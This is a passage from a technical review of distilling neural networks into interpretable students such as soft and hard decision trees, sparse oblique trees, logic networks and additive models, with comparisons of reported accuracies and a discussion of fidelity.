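Frosst and Hinton tested their method on handwritten digits, on Connect 4 positions labelled with the game's outcome, and on the Letter dataset, which describes printed capital letters by simple numerical measurements. These are their test accuracies:

| Dataset | Tree depth | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
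| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher raised the tree's accuracy by two to three percentage points on each dataset. On the digits, errors on the 10,000 test images fell from 555 to 324, which closed about half the gap between the tree and the network. On Letter, where the teacher was an ensemble of networks, the gain closed only about a sixth of the gap. On Connect 4, the soft tree was more accurate even without a teacher than another tree trained by gradient descent, which Frosst and Hinton cite as reaching 76.50% at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20. They don't report how much any of these figures varied across repeated runs.

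How the tree is trained helps explain the filters that Frosst and Hinton found readable. An image affects a node's weights in proportion to the probability that it reaches the node, so the node that separates 3s from 8s in their depth-4 tree learned almost entirely from images of those two digits. The root of the Connect 4 tree learned from every position. Frosst and Hinton think its split between edge and centre games was useful because the two kinds of game develop differently. They inferred this from the filter's appearance, and the split may reflect Connect 4 itself, in which case a tree would find it without any network.

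An independent attempt to reproduce the digit results, *distill nn tree*, trained trees of depth 4. Accuracy was 80.88% with true labels and 90.71% with a teacher that scored 99.29%. This gain of almost ten points is much larger than Frosst and Hinton's, but the tree trained on true labels may have been poorly tuned, since the author did not search exhaustively for good settings. Another reimplementation, *Soft Decision Tree*, reached 94.15% without a teacher at depth 5, only one level deeper, and 94.38% at depth 7. Both figures are close to Frosst and Hinton's for a tree without a teacher, and the small difference between them suggests that extra depth adds little once such a tree is well trained.

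Soft trees can be accurate without a teacher if their leaves are more complicated. Bertsimas and colleagues trained theirs on true labels alone and averaged 97.64% accuracy on the digits at depth 4. At depth 8 they averaged 98.27%, well above Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree. But each of their leaves computes its answer from all the pixels, which takes 7,840 weights for ten digits, while a leaf in Frosst and Hinton's tree stores ten numbers. The more complicated leaves account for part of the gain in accuracy, but they are harder to read than leaves with fixed answers.

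Recent work has more often reused the soft tree than retested whether learning from a trained network improves it. Shamir reimplemented Frosst and Hinton's tree in 2025 and trained trees of depth 3 on the true labels of seven medical datasets. Their average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a hard tree of the same depth and 0.88 for logistic regression, a linear model that is easier to read than either. Yang's ordinary soft trees, from 2026, reached 92.3% on a smaller set of digit images, also without a teacher. Neither study compares the same tree with and without distillation, so neither tests the gains reported in 2017.

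### Hard trees trained on soft labels

Ordinary hard trees can also learn from soft labels. They cannot do so by gradient descent, because a small change in a threshold usually changes no prediction, but researchers have found other methods.

*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) turns classification into a regression problem by training a tree to predict the network's logits, the raw class scores before the softmax. The tree chooses splits that reduce the squared error over all the classes together. Logits preserve differences that almost vanish among probabilities. In their example, a picture of a dog has a probability of one in a million of being a cow and one in a billion of being a car. The corresponding logits differ by about 7.

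They compared this tree with ordinary trees trained on true labels, using two standard criteria for choosing splits. The table shows test accuracy, with the better of the two ordinary trees in each case:

| Maximum depth | Digits, ordinary | Digits, with teacher | Connect 4, ordinary | Connect 4, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68.5% | 71.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 67.5% | 70.7% |
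| 10 | 84.5% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

The teacher improved the trees at every depth Liu and colleagues tried, but the trees remained far less accurate than the networks, which scored 99.25% on the digits and 86.62% on Connect 4. The Connect 4 figures are less impressive than they look, because always predicting a win for the first player would be correct for 65.8% of the games in the dataset. When Liu and colleagues removed the limit on depth, the teacher's benefit on the digits shrank to about 0.9 percentage points. They attributed this to the ordinary tree growing much deeper to reach its accuracy.

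Li and colleagues grow a classification tree in the usual way but replace counts of true labels with averages of mixed labels. They stop splitting a group when the teacher's most probable class is the same for every example in it. On the digits, an ordinary tree scored 87.55% with 5,957 nodes, including leaves. The best of three network teachers raised accuracy to 88.57% and reduced the tree to 5,173 nodes. They also used forests of decision trees as teachers on ten other datasets, and the student was more accurate than an ordinary tree on all of them. On Connect 4, teaching with a random forest raised the tree's accuracy from 71.73% to 76.69%, above the forest's own 75.38%, and cut the number of nodes from 18,152 to 8,813.

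They attribute the smaller trees to better splits. The stopping rule probably contributes too, because an example with an unusual true label no longer forces further splits if the teacher disagrees with that label. They did not prune any of the trees, and pruning would have made the ordinary ones smaller as well. A tree with 8,813 nodes is still far too large for anyone to read as a whole, although each path through it is a list of simple tests.

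*MotherTree* (2026) uses a simpler method for its distilled baselines. It gives each training example a single label, drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "8" has a 70% chance of being labeled "3". Any tree algorithm can use these labels, and over many similar examples their proportions match the soft targets. Small groups near the bottom of the tree have too few examples to average out the randomness, so the method loses precision where soft labels would help most.

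Li and colleagues argue that a soft decision tree is a tree-shaped neural network and is much harder to interpret than an ordinary, or hard, tree. On digit recognition, Frosst and Hinton's distilled soft tree was about eight points more accurate than Li and colleagues' best hard tree, and it had 255 tests compared with roughly 2,600. But each of its tests weighs all 784 pixels, while each test in the hard tree uses only one. Most of the soft tree's accuracy advantage was present without a teacher, when it led by about seven points (94.45% to 87.55%). Distillation added 2.3 points to the soft tree and 1.0 to the hard one.

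## Why sparsity makes the tree easier to read

Frosst and Hinton's digit tree explains a prediction by the eight tests on the path to one leaf. Yoo and Sael (2019), in *EDiT*, count how many numbers such an explanation contains. With $d$ tests, $p$ features and $K$ classes, the weights, biases and leaf values add up to

$$d\,(p+1) + K$$

For eight tests, 784 pixels and ten digits, the reader has 8 × 785 + 10 = 6,290 numbers to read. If each test used only ten pixels, there would be 8 × 11 + 10 = 98, although the reader would also need to know which ten. Halving the depth and keeping every pixel would still leave 3,150 numbers, so for images, removing weights helps far more than removing levels.

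Researchers shorten explanations by setting most of the weights in each test to zero, by removing nodes, or by allowing only one feature per test. These changes don't always go together. An ordinary hard tree has the simplest possible tests, but a deep one may use dozens of different features, and someone who wants to understand the whole model has to know what all of them mean. Blanquero, Carrizosa and colleagues (2019), in *Sparsity in Optimal Randomized Classification Trees*, call few features per test local sparsity and few features in the whole tree global sparsity. They train trees with probabilistic, oblique splits and add a penalty for each:

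$$\lambda^L \sum_j \sum_t |a_{jt}| \;+\; \lambda^G \sum_j \max_t |a_{jt}|$$

Here $a_{jt}$ is the weight of feature $j$ at node $t$. The first term penalizes every weight. The second penalizes each feature only for its largest weight anywhere in the tree. Once a tree gives age a large weight at one node, giving it weights up to that size at other nodes doesn't increase this term, but using blood pressure for the first time does. On all their datasets, Blanquero and colleagues could improve both kinds of sparsity without losing accuracy.

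### What a zero weight means

If age has a weight of exactly zero at a node, changing a patient's age cannot change that node's decision, and anyone can check this. In a hard tree, if age has zero weight at every test on a patient's path, the tree would make the same prediction for that patient at any age. In a soft tree that predicts from its most probable leaf, the same guarantee holds if that leaf's path probability is above 0.5. Otherwise, a change in age might make another leaf more probable.

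Unlike zero weights, many small weights can together change a node's decision. If 100 inked pixels each have a weight of 0.01, they add 1 to the node's score, enough to raise the probability of sending the input right from 0.5 to 0.73. A person looking at the filter would probably see those pixels as blank.

This claim applies only to the student. If the student gives age zero weight, the network may still use it, but the zero weight suggests an easy test of changing the age in the network's input and checking whether its output changes.

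### Penalties that make weights sparse

The usual way to get zero weights is an L1 penalty, which is also used to make linear models sparse. It adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. This pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, pulls a weight of 0.01 only a hundredth as hard as a weight of 1, so it shrinks large weights but leaves many small nonzero ones.

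Ordinary gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero. If each step moves a weight by 0.001 and the weight is now 0.0003, the next step takes it to −0.0007 and the following step brings it back. Yang notes that L1 typically produces weights near zero for this kind of tree, so a designer who wants exact zeros has to choose a threshold and remove every weight whose magnitude is below it.

L1 also has a cheap way out. Shrinking all the weights at a node by the same factor lowers the penalty without making the node any sparser, and only makes its decisions softer. Yang therefore penalises how widely a node spreads its weight, regardless of the total. If $\rho_j$ is the share of a node's absolute weight that belongs to feature $j$, the effective number of features is

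$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}$$

Four equal weights give 4, and two weights with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. Yang's concentration penalty is lower for nodes with a larger $\sum_j \rho_j^2$. The table shows averages over five training runs without a teacher, on a wine dataset with 13 chemical measurements and on the 64-pixel digit images.

| Penalty | Wine: effective features | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features | Digits: accuracy |
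|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 100.0% | 45.3 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.2 | 100.0% | 30.1 | 94.9% |
| L2 | 8.5 | 100.0% | 43.3 | 96.0% |
| Concentration | 1.5 | 93.9% | 9.1 | 94.6% |

On the digits, every penalty made the tree more accurate, probably because the unpenalised tree was fitting noise. On the wines, concentration led to about two more errors among 36 test cases. The effective number of pixels per node averaged 9.1 on the digits but varied a lot. The largest weight at a node held 70% of the total on average, and a node with that share has an effective number of about 2 at most, so a minority of nodes must still have been using many pixels.

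The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1. Yang tried only one penalty strength and averaged the penalty over all 4,032 weights in the digit tree, so it pushed each weight toward zero only very weakly. A stronger L1 penalty would have removed more weights.

### EDiT

Yoo and Sael combine sparse weights with fewer nodes. Their teacher is a random forest of 100 trees, which is hard to read because every tree contributes to every prediction. They train a soft tree of depth 8 on an equal mixture of the forest's probabilities and the true labels, and compare three ways of making its weights sparse:

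- An L1 penalty during training, on the weights and biases of the inner nodes.
- Pruning by size, which trains the tree with all its weights, keeps a chosen fraction of the largest ones at each node, and then trains the remaining weights a little more.
- Random masking, which switches off a random selection of weights before training begins.

Yoo and Sael also remove branches that few inputs reach. All the weights start at zero, so at first every input spreads evenly over the 256 leaves, and each leaf receives about 0.4% of it. As training makes the splits uneven, some branches receive less and less. After each pass through the data, they delete any node whose average share has fallen below 0.1%. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty to keep such branches in use, whereas EDiT removes them on the assumption that the tree doesn't need them. On MAGIC, a dataset of simulated telescope signals, half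 the nodes were gone after 8 passes and two-thirds after 52, while accuracy on held-out data kept improving.

Yoo and Sael tested the method on eight datasets with 8 to 166 features. The trees had 2.2 to 39.0 times fewer parameters than a plain soft tree and 6.4 to 498.4 times fewer than the forest, with what Yoo and Sael describe as a minor loss of accuracy. On two datasets, the trees were smaller than ordinary hard trees, which had no depth limit and grew to 27 and 38 levels. Each node kept about half its weights, which accounts for only a factor of about two, so most of the largest reductions must have come from removing branches.

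Removing a branch simplifies the tree as a whole but doesn't necessarily shorten the path to the remaining leaves. On Musk-2, a dataset with 166 features, a path of eight tests with half the weights would still involve 8 × 84 + 2 = 674 numbers, down from 1,338. Yoo and Sael also tried keeping a fifth or a tenth of the weights, but accuracy fell more noticeably.

Pruning by size and random masking both worked well, but a reader can learn more from a pruned tree. Pruning removes features that had small weights in the full tree. Random masking can remove a feature whatever its weight, so a reader can't tell from its absence whether it matters. Yoo and Sael acknowledge that a masked tree cannot learn a consistent decision process.

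L1 regularization did worst, failing to remove enough parameters even at high strengths. Yoo and Sael think a strong penalty stopped the tree from exploring enough possible solutions. They measured accuracy and size but not fidelity to the forest, so their results show that a small soft tree can replace a forest, but not how well it describes one.

### Annealing, freezing and pruning

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, had much more success with L1. (This is a different Yang from the one who proposed the concentration penalty.) They wanted bridge maintenance rules that engineers could inspect, and they trained soft trees directly, without a teacher. Their method turns a soft tree into a hard one with oblique splits, then deletes any unnecessary parts.

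The conversion, called freezing, replaces the sigmoid at each node with a threshold, so a positive score sends the input right and any other score sends it left. It also replaces the probabilities at each leaf with the most likely class. Freezing can damage a soft tree because the tree may have learned to rely on blending several leaves, and a frozen tree uses only one.

Annealing reduces the damage. Moayyedi and Yang raise the inverse temperature from 1 to 100 during training, multiplying it by the same factor at each stage, so it reaches 10 halfway through. Early on, the soft decisions let gradient descent move the splits. Later, the decisions become nearly all-or-nothing while training can still adjust the tree to work without blending.

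They tested this on 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes, separated by curved boundaries. The tree had 63 inner nodes, with six tests on each path. These are the test accuracies:

| Inverse temperature | Soft tree | Frozen tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 100 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Raised from 0.01 to 100 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
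| Raised from 1 to 100 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

A tree trained with sharp decisions from the start lost little when frozen, but it performed poorly because only points very close to a boundary affected its weights. Starting at 1 and annealing gave the best soft tree, which lost almost nothing when frozen. A neural network with a similar number of parameters scored 97.80%.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán argue in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* that freezing a soft tree degrades its accuracy considerably and is worse than training a hard tree directly. The second row of the table supports the first part of this claim, but the last row contradicts it, at least for one simple dataset. Annealing a tree with hundreds of features could be harder.

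Once the tree is frozen, Moayyedi and Yang set very small weights to zero and apply three pruning routines in order:

1. They remove trivial nodes. If all the weights at a node are zero, only its bias is left, and the node sends every input the same way. They delete it and connect its parent directly to the child that receives the inputs.
2. They remove impossible paths. If one test requires $x_1 + x_2 > 5$ and a later one on the same path requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, no input can pass both. A linear program, a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, checks each path for such contradictions.
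3. They merge identical leaves. If both branches of a node end in the same class, the test makes no difference, so a single leaf replaces it.

The second and third routines change no predictions, but they work only on a hard tree. In a soft tree, a path with contradictory tests still has some probability, and two leaves with the same most likely class may give different probabilities. On the artificial data, Moayyedi and Yang could remove a substantial number of nodes on impossible paths even when they set no weights to zero.

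The bridge example shows how far this can go. The soft tree had 1,023 tests on four features, which were the proportions of a bridge's steel girders in each of four states of repair. After freezing and pruning, one test remained:

$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0$$

Here $s_1$ is the proportion in the best state and $s_2$ the proportion in the second best. The rule calls for a repair if the inequality holds and routine maintenance otherwise. In simulations, the average cost was 1,594 units with this single test, compared with 1,577 for the full soft tree, which has 1,023 tests, and 1,541 for a neural network.

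Even a rule this short needs careful reading. Because the weight on $s_2$ is so small, the rule is roughly equivalent to "repair unless about 70% of the girders are in the best state". Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$, but if $s_1$ is 0.6 and $s_2$ is 0.1, the left side is about −0.51 and the rule's output is a repair. A reader can check this with a pocket calculator, but trying to do the same with the original tree would be hopeless.

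### Why L1 worked for bridges and failed in EDiT

Nobody has run the two methods on the same data, but the differences in their set-ups suggest an explanation. When L1 pushes all of a node's weights to zero, the result depends on the bias. Moayyedi and Yang don't penalise biases, because these act as the thresholds of the tests. A node with zero weights and a non-zero bias sends everything one way once the tree is frozen, so they can delete it. EDiT penalises biases as well as weights. A node whose weights and bias are all near zero sends about half of every input down each branch, so neither branch becomes empty enough for EDiT to remove. Penalising biases may therefore have blocked the branch removal that produced most of EDiT's savings.

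EDiT also starts with every weight at zero, and the L1 penalty tends to keep it there. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the share of inputs that reach the node and to $p(1-p)$. For a node on the lowest level, these start at 1/128 and 1/4, so their product is about 0.002. If the node's two leaves differ in loss by 1 and the feature has a value of 1, the strongest penalty Yoo and Sael tried, 0.01, is about five times as large as the gradient, so the weight would stay close to zero.

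Annealing also helps, by letting the tree combine small weights with sharp decisions. At an inverse temperature of 1, a node needs large weights to make a sharp decision, and L1 discourages large weights. At 100, a weight of 0.05 has the same effect as a weight of 5 had at the start. Moayyedi and Yang also delete weights below a stated threshold. Yoo and Sael describe no such step for L1, and weights left near zero would still count as parameters.

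Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use L1 successfully with 400 features, so the bridge tree's small number of features (four, compared with up to 166 in EDiT's datasets) may not explain why L1 worked there. Their tree replaces the last layers of an image network and learns from that network's outputs. It is hard throughout training. They train one node at a time, finding which branch would give each example the better result and fitting a sparse linear classifier to predict that branch. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, the tree had 12 leaves and 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaced. Its error rate was 11.7%, about one percentage point worse than the network's.

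Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also found that an ordinary L1 penalty leaves the root much denser than the nodes below it. All 60,000 training images pass through the root, so its contribution to the total loss is large compared with a fixed penalty, while a node near the leaves handles only a few thousand images. A dense root is awkward for readers because every path starts there. When they made the penalty proportional to the number of images at each node, the root used 122 of the 400 features. In another of their trees, with a weaker penalty on nodes that handle many images, the root used 341.

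Too strong an L1 penalty ruins any of these trees. Blanquero and colleagues prove that above a certain penalty strength, a tree whose weights are all zero becomes a stationary point, so gradient descent stays there if it reaches it. Such a tree is perfectly sparse but gives every input the same prediction. When Moayyedi and Yang made their penalty ten times stronger, the average cost of managing a bridge rose from 1,577 to 3,754.

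### One feature per test

Silva and colleagues reduce every test to a single feature after training. At each node they keep the weight with the largest absolute value, set the others to zero, and divide the threshold by the weight they kept. For example, a node with weights (2, 1.5) and bias −1 becomes the test "is the first feature above 0.5?". The new test is easy to read, but it can reverse the node's decisions. The original node gives the input (0.4, 0.8) a score of 1 and sends it right, while the new test sends it left.

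Silva and colleagues tried this on trees that control simulated systems, such as a cart balancing a pole or a spacecraft landing on the moon. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, repeated the approach on some of the same tasks. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Tested by | Soft tree | One feature per test |
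|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | Silva and colleagues | 500 | 499.5 |
| Cart pole | Marton and colleagues | 500 | 128 |
| Lunar lander | Silva and colleagues | 97.9 | −88 |
| Lunar lander | Marton and colleagues | −124 | −221 |
| Wildfire tracking | Silva and colleagues | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| Pendulum | Marton and colleagues | −310 | −1,343 |

The cart-pole results are the most informative because two soft trees with perfect scores performed very differently once each node was reduced to a single feature. How much a tree loses depends on whether its nodes already rely mainly on one feature, which ordinary training does not encourage. A concentration penalty might help. In one of Yang's cart-pole runs, it raised the largest weight's average share at each node from 47% to 82%, and the tree still succeeded every time. Yang suggests reducing such trees to one feature per node but has not tested this.

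A better-tested solution is to train the tree with one feature per test from the start. Marton and colleagues do this with gradient descent and a straight-through operator. When the tree makes a prediction, each node uses only its highest-scoring feature and a hard threshold. The straight-through operator treats these hard choices as if they were smooth when calculating the gradient. People then read the same tree that was trained, with no conversion that could make it worse. These trees scored 500 on cart pole, −323 on pendulum and −57 on lunar lander, where a neural network scored 241. After pruning, they had about 50 nodes on average, including leaves.

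*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) describes a similar method with one more step. Before choosing a feature, each node converts its scores into weights with entmax, a function that resembles softmax but gives low-scoring features a weight of exactly zero. The node then chooses from the short list of features that remain.

Single-feature tests can also make a tree much larger. When Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trained one-feature trees on the same 400 network features, the best standard tree had 5,567 nodes and 31 levels. Its error rate was 23.4%, twice that of their sparse oblique tree. Using a few features per test may be a better compromise when the important patterns combine several features.

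### Networks of logic gates

Differentiable logic networks also limit how many inputs each decision can use, although they are not trees. The first layer turns measurements into yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an enzyme level is above 40. Each unit in the following layers is a logic gate, such as AND or OR, with two inputs. The last layer counts how many of the gates connected to each class are on, and the network predicts the class with the highest count.

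*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) trains these models with a neural network as the teacher. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of possible operations and inputs, which allows gradient descent. Training alternates between choosing the operations and choosing the connections, and then fixes each gate to its most likely form. The loss combines the true labels with the teacher's soft targets.

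Suh and Jha tested four versions of this on 20 tabular datasets. They report improvements of up to 15 percentage points, but that figure comes from one version on one dataset of liver patients. Averaged over all 20 datasets, the logic networks scored 76.9% without a teacher and between 76.4% and 77.9% with one, depending on the version, so the teacher helped very little. The teachers themselves averaged 85.5%. The students are sparse because of how they are built and would be equally sparse without distillation.

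One of Suh and Jha's examples shows both the benefit and the risk of a short explanation. A logic network for detecting hepatitis C used only 4 of 12 available features. It correctly classified one patient as diseased, and they traced the decision to three enzyme levels: alkaline phosphatase (ALP) above 40.62, aspartate aminotransferase (AST) below 55.09 and gamma-glutamyl transferase (GGT) below about 36. But the explanation leaves out the evidence for "healthy", which was almost as strong (the count was 8 for "disease" and 7 for "healthy"). The explanation is at least short enough for a doctor to notice that low AST and GGT values counted towards disease, which seems odd because liver damage tends to raise both.

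### Where sparse weights can mislead

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature, so the choice of units affects which weights a method removes. Measuring height in centimetres instead of metres makes its weight smaller. Pruning by size is then more likely to delete the weight, but L1 is more likely to keep it, because it penalizes smaller weights less. Two sparse trees could therefore differ in whether they use height only because of the units. Yoo and Sael, like Yang, avoid the worst of this by rescaling the features before training.

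Even after rescaling, a zero weight on blood pressure might mean only that another, correlated measurement contains the same information. Suppose two features are always equal. A node could give them weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) and make the same decisions with the same L1 penalty of 1. If the features are almost equal, small chance differences in the data determine which one keeps its weight, and retraining on a slightly different sample may select the other. Yang's concentration penalty makes this more likely because it discourages splitting the weight between them.

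Dropping a feature matters most when the student is supposed to describe a network, because the network might still use that feature. The two models would agree on ordinary patients, in whom the dropped feature moves with the ones the student kept, and disagree on an unusual patient in whom it doesn't. Someone who had read only the student would wrongly expect the network to ignore the dropped feature.

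A test with few features is also not always more meaningful. Frosst and Hinton's filter for telling 3s from 8s has 784 weights, and people can understand it because the weights form a picture. A test of whether one pixel near the middle is dark has only one weight, but it gives a reader much less idea of what pattern the tree detects. For images, the original tree is easier to read than its 6,290 numbers suggest, and a tree with 98 may not be 64 times easier. Only experiments with readers can show how much easier it is.

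Some researchers change the features instead. *ConceptTree* (2026) describes a robot-control tree that tests named concepts related to the task. The paper reports that the tree used concepts more selectively than a sparse linear model given the same concepts, with a few dominant ones explaining most of each decision, and that it was better suited to diagnosing individual steps. A test on a named concept is much easier to understand than a test on a pixel, but readers have to trust that the system detects the concept correctly.

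## Additive and sparse linear models as students

A tree can spread the effect of one feature over many tests. To see how a network's estimate of risk changes with age, a reader has to find every test that uses age and work out how they combine. An additive student shows the whole effect of age in a single curve. But that curve is the same for every patient unless the student also has interaction terms.

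### Fitting the curves

Tan and colleagues train their student on the network's outputs alone, without the true labels. The student is a constant $h_0$ plus one curve $h_i$ for each of $p$ features. They choose these to minimise the average squared difference from the network's output $F$ over $n$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{p} h_i(x^t_i)\Big)^2$$

For a network that predicts a quantity, $F$ is the prediction. For a two-class classifier, it is the logit, or log-odds, because contributions add up more naturally on that scale. Suppose two symptoms each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. The first raises the probability of disease from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it to 98%. The symptoms seem to interact on the probability scale, even though each adds the same amount to the logit with or without the other.

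Tan and colleagues build the curves with either boosted trees or splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The boosting algorithm takes the features in turn. For each feature, it fits a small tree to the remaining error using only that feature, then adds the tree's output to the feature's curve. It cycles through the features many times, and averaging over many trees makes the result less erratic. Trees follow sudden jumps better than splines do, but their curves are more jagged where there is little data.

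### Reading a feature shape

A feature shape plots a feature's contribution to the output against the feature's value. To reproduce a prediction, a reader adds the height of each curve at that case's value to the constant. If the temperature curve is at −0.2 for 15 degrees and at 0.3 for 20 degrees, warming from 15 to 20 raises the student's prediction by 0.5, whatever the values of the other features. Only differences in height within a curve matter, because raising a curve by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 changes no prediction.

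Many explanation methods give each feature a single importance number instead of a feature shape. This number can be calculated from the shape, for example by averaging the size of the contributions, but it doesn't contain enough information to recover the shape. On working days, demand for rental bicycles peaks between 7 and 9 in the morning and between 5 and 7 in the evening. A reader could infer from a high importance score that the hour matters, but not that demand has two peaks.

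Some questions about an additive model are hard to answer even when its curves are known. A doctor might ask for the smallest set of a patient's measurements that guarantees the predicted class, whatever the other measurements are. Checking one candidate set means finding the least favourable point on the curve of every measurement outside it. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that an algorithm can find the smallest set efficiently when the curves are splines. The problem can become intractable for continuous features if a neural network computes each curve, because finding a curve's lowest point is then hard.

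### What happens to interactions

If the network's output is not a sum of one-feature functions, an additive student can only approximate it. When the features are independent of each other, the best approximation follows a simple rule. Each curve is a conditional mean, which is the network's average output among cases with a given value of the feature, minus its overall average:

$$h_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[F(x)\mid x_i] - \mathbb{E}[F(x)], \qquad h_0 = \mathbb{E}[F(x)]$$

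Suppose a network computes $x_1 x_2$, where the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform on (−1, 1). At any value of $x_1$, positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel, so the average output is 0, and the same holds with the features swapped. The additive student's curves for both features are therefore flat, and it explains none of the variance. A reader would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine the output.

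If the features are uniform on (0, 1) instead, $x_2$ averages 1/2, so the average output at a given $x_1$ is $x_1/2$. The best student is

$$\hat{F}(x) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

and its error is $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$. Each factor has a variance of 1/12, so the error has a variance of 1/144. The network's output has a variance of 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144, so the student explains 6/7 of it, or 86%.

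The network computes the same function in both cases, and only the data differ. If both features have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the student explains a share of $2m^2/(2m^2+v)$, which is 98% when they are uniform on (1, 2). High fidelity on one population therefore doesn't show that a network has no interactions, or that the student will match it on another population.

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) shows a similar cancellation in a simulation. The outcome follows a rising line plus a wave in $x_1$, and a second feature turns the wave upside down in half the cases. An additive model trained directly on these data produced an almost straight line for $x_1$, because the upright and inverted waves cancel on average.

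### Correlated features

Conditional means no longer give the best student when features are correlated. Suppose a network's output is $x_1$, and $x_2$ tends to rise with $x_1$. The average output then rises with $x_2$, even though the network does not use $x_2$. Distillation can avoid this mistake because it fits all the curves together, so each curve captures only what the others do not explain. With enough data, the curve for $x_2$ would be flat.

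Correlation does more harm in combination with interactions. Take $x_1 x_2$ again, with two normally distributed features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The best curves are

$$h_i(x_i) = \frac{r}{1+r^2}\,(x_i^2 - 1)$$

Without correlation they are flat, as before. With a correlation of 0.5 they are U-shaped and explain 64% of the variance, even though the network is the same. This is because the two features now tend to have the same sign, so their product tends to be positive.

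In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a later version of the same paper, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) used bicycle rental data to test the effect of correlation between features. They doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the temperature curve, as it should, but also in the curve for "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. When they instead raised rentals at humidities between 55 and 65, the curve for humidity, which is only weakly correlated with the other features, rose in that range.

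The second temperature bump may accurately describe the network. The data didn't show which of the two temperatures caused the extra rentals, so the network may have learned to use both. Changing one temperature at a time in the network's input would show whether it did, but this would require days that feel much colder or warmer than they are, and the training data contained no such days.

### Tests of the curves

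Tan and colleagues tested whether the students' curves describe the network or merely the data by using a function whose true curves they knew. The function was a sum of eight one-feature terms, and they added two features that had no effect. They trained two networks. The large one, with two layers of 512 units, had a root-mean-square error of 0.14, and the small one, with a single layer of 8 units, had an error of 0.48. The large network's student had curves close to the true ones except at sharp bends, while the small network's student captured only their rough outline. An additive model trained directly on the data had an error of just 0.02, which shows that this kind of model could fit the true curves, so the students' departures from them must have come from the networks.

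The departures also helped predict where the networks would fail. On points where the large network's curves differed from the true ones, its error rose from 0.14 to 0.17. On points where the small network's curves were right, its error fell from 0.48 to 0.42. Both changes are modest but in the expected direction.

Tan and colleagues then added three interactions to the function, including $x_1 x_2$ with both features uniform on (−1, 1). The curve for $x_2$ stayed the same, as the rule for conditional means predicts. Another new term, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, averages $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ at a given $x_4$, so the curve for $x_4$ gained a peak at zero. The student's root-mean-square difference from the large network rose from 0.08 to 0.35. The term $x_1 x_2$ alone has a root-mean-square size of 0.33, so if the network learned it well, most of the mismatch comes from this interaction, which does not show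 in the student's curves.

On real data, they compared distillation with three other ways of drawing a curve for each feature:

- Partial dependence sets the feature to one value in every example, averages the network's predictions, and repeats this for each value.
- The gradient method multiplies the feature's value by the slope of the network's output with respect to it, and averages the results at each value.
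- Shapley values divide each prediction among the features according to how much each one changes the output when added to the others. Tan and colleagues averaged these at each value too.

The table gives the root-mean-square difference between each set of curves and the large network's output on five datasets. The scales differ between datasets, and lower is better.

| Method | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | MAGIC | Pneumonia | Credit risk |
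|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Distillation was bound to do well because, unlike the other methods, it minimises the error reported in the table, so the size of its lead is more informative than the lead itself. If the features were independent, partial dependence would give the conditional means, which are the best additive fit. Its much larger error on the loan data therefore probably reflects correlated features, although Tan and colleagues attribute it to overly smooth curves. Shapley values do far better when used case by case than when averaged into curves. On the bicycle data, their error in predicting rentals was 0.37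 case by case and 1.02 after averaging. The case-by-case error is about the same as the network's 0.38 because the values for each case add up to the network's prediction by design.

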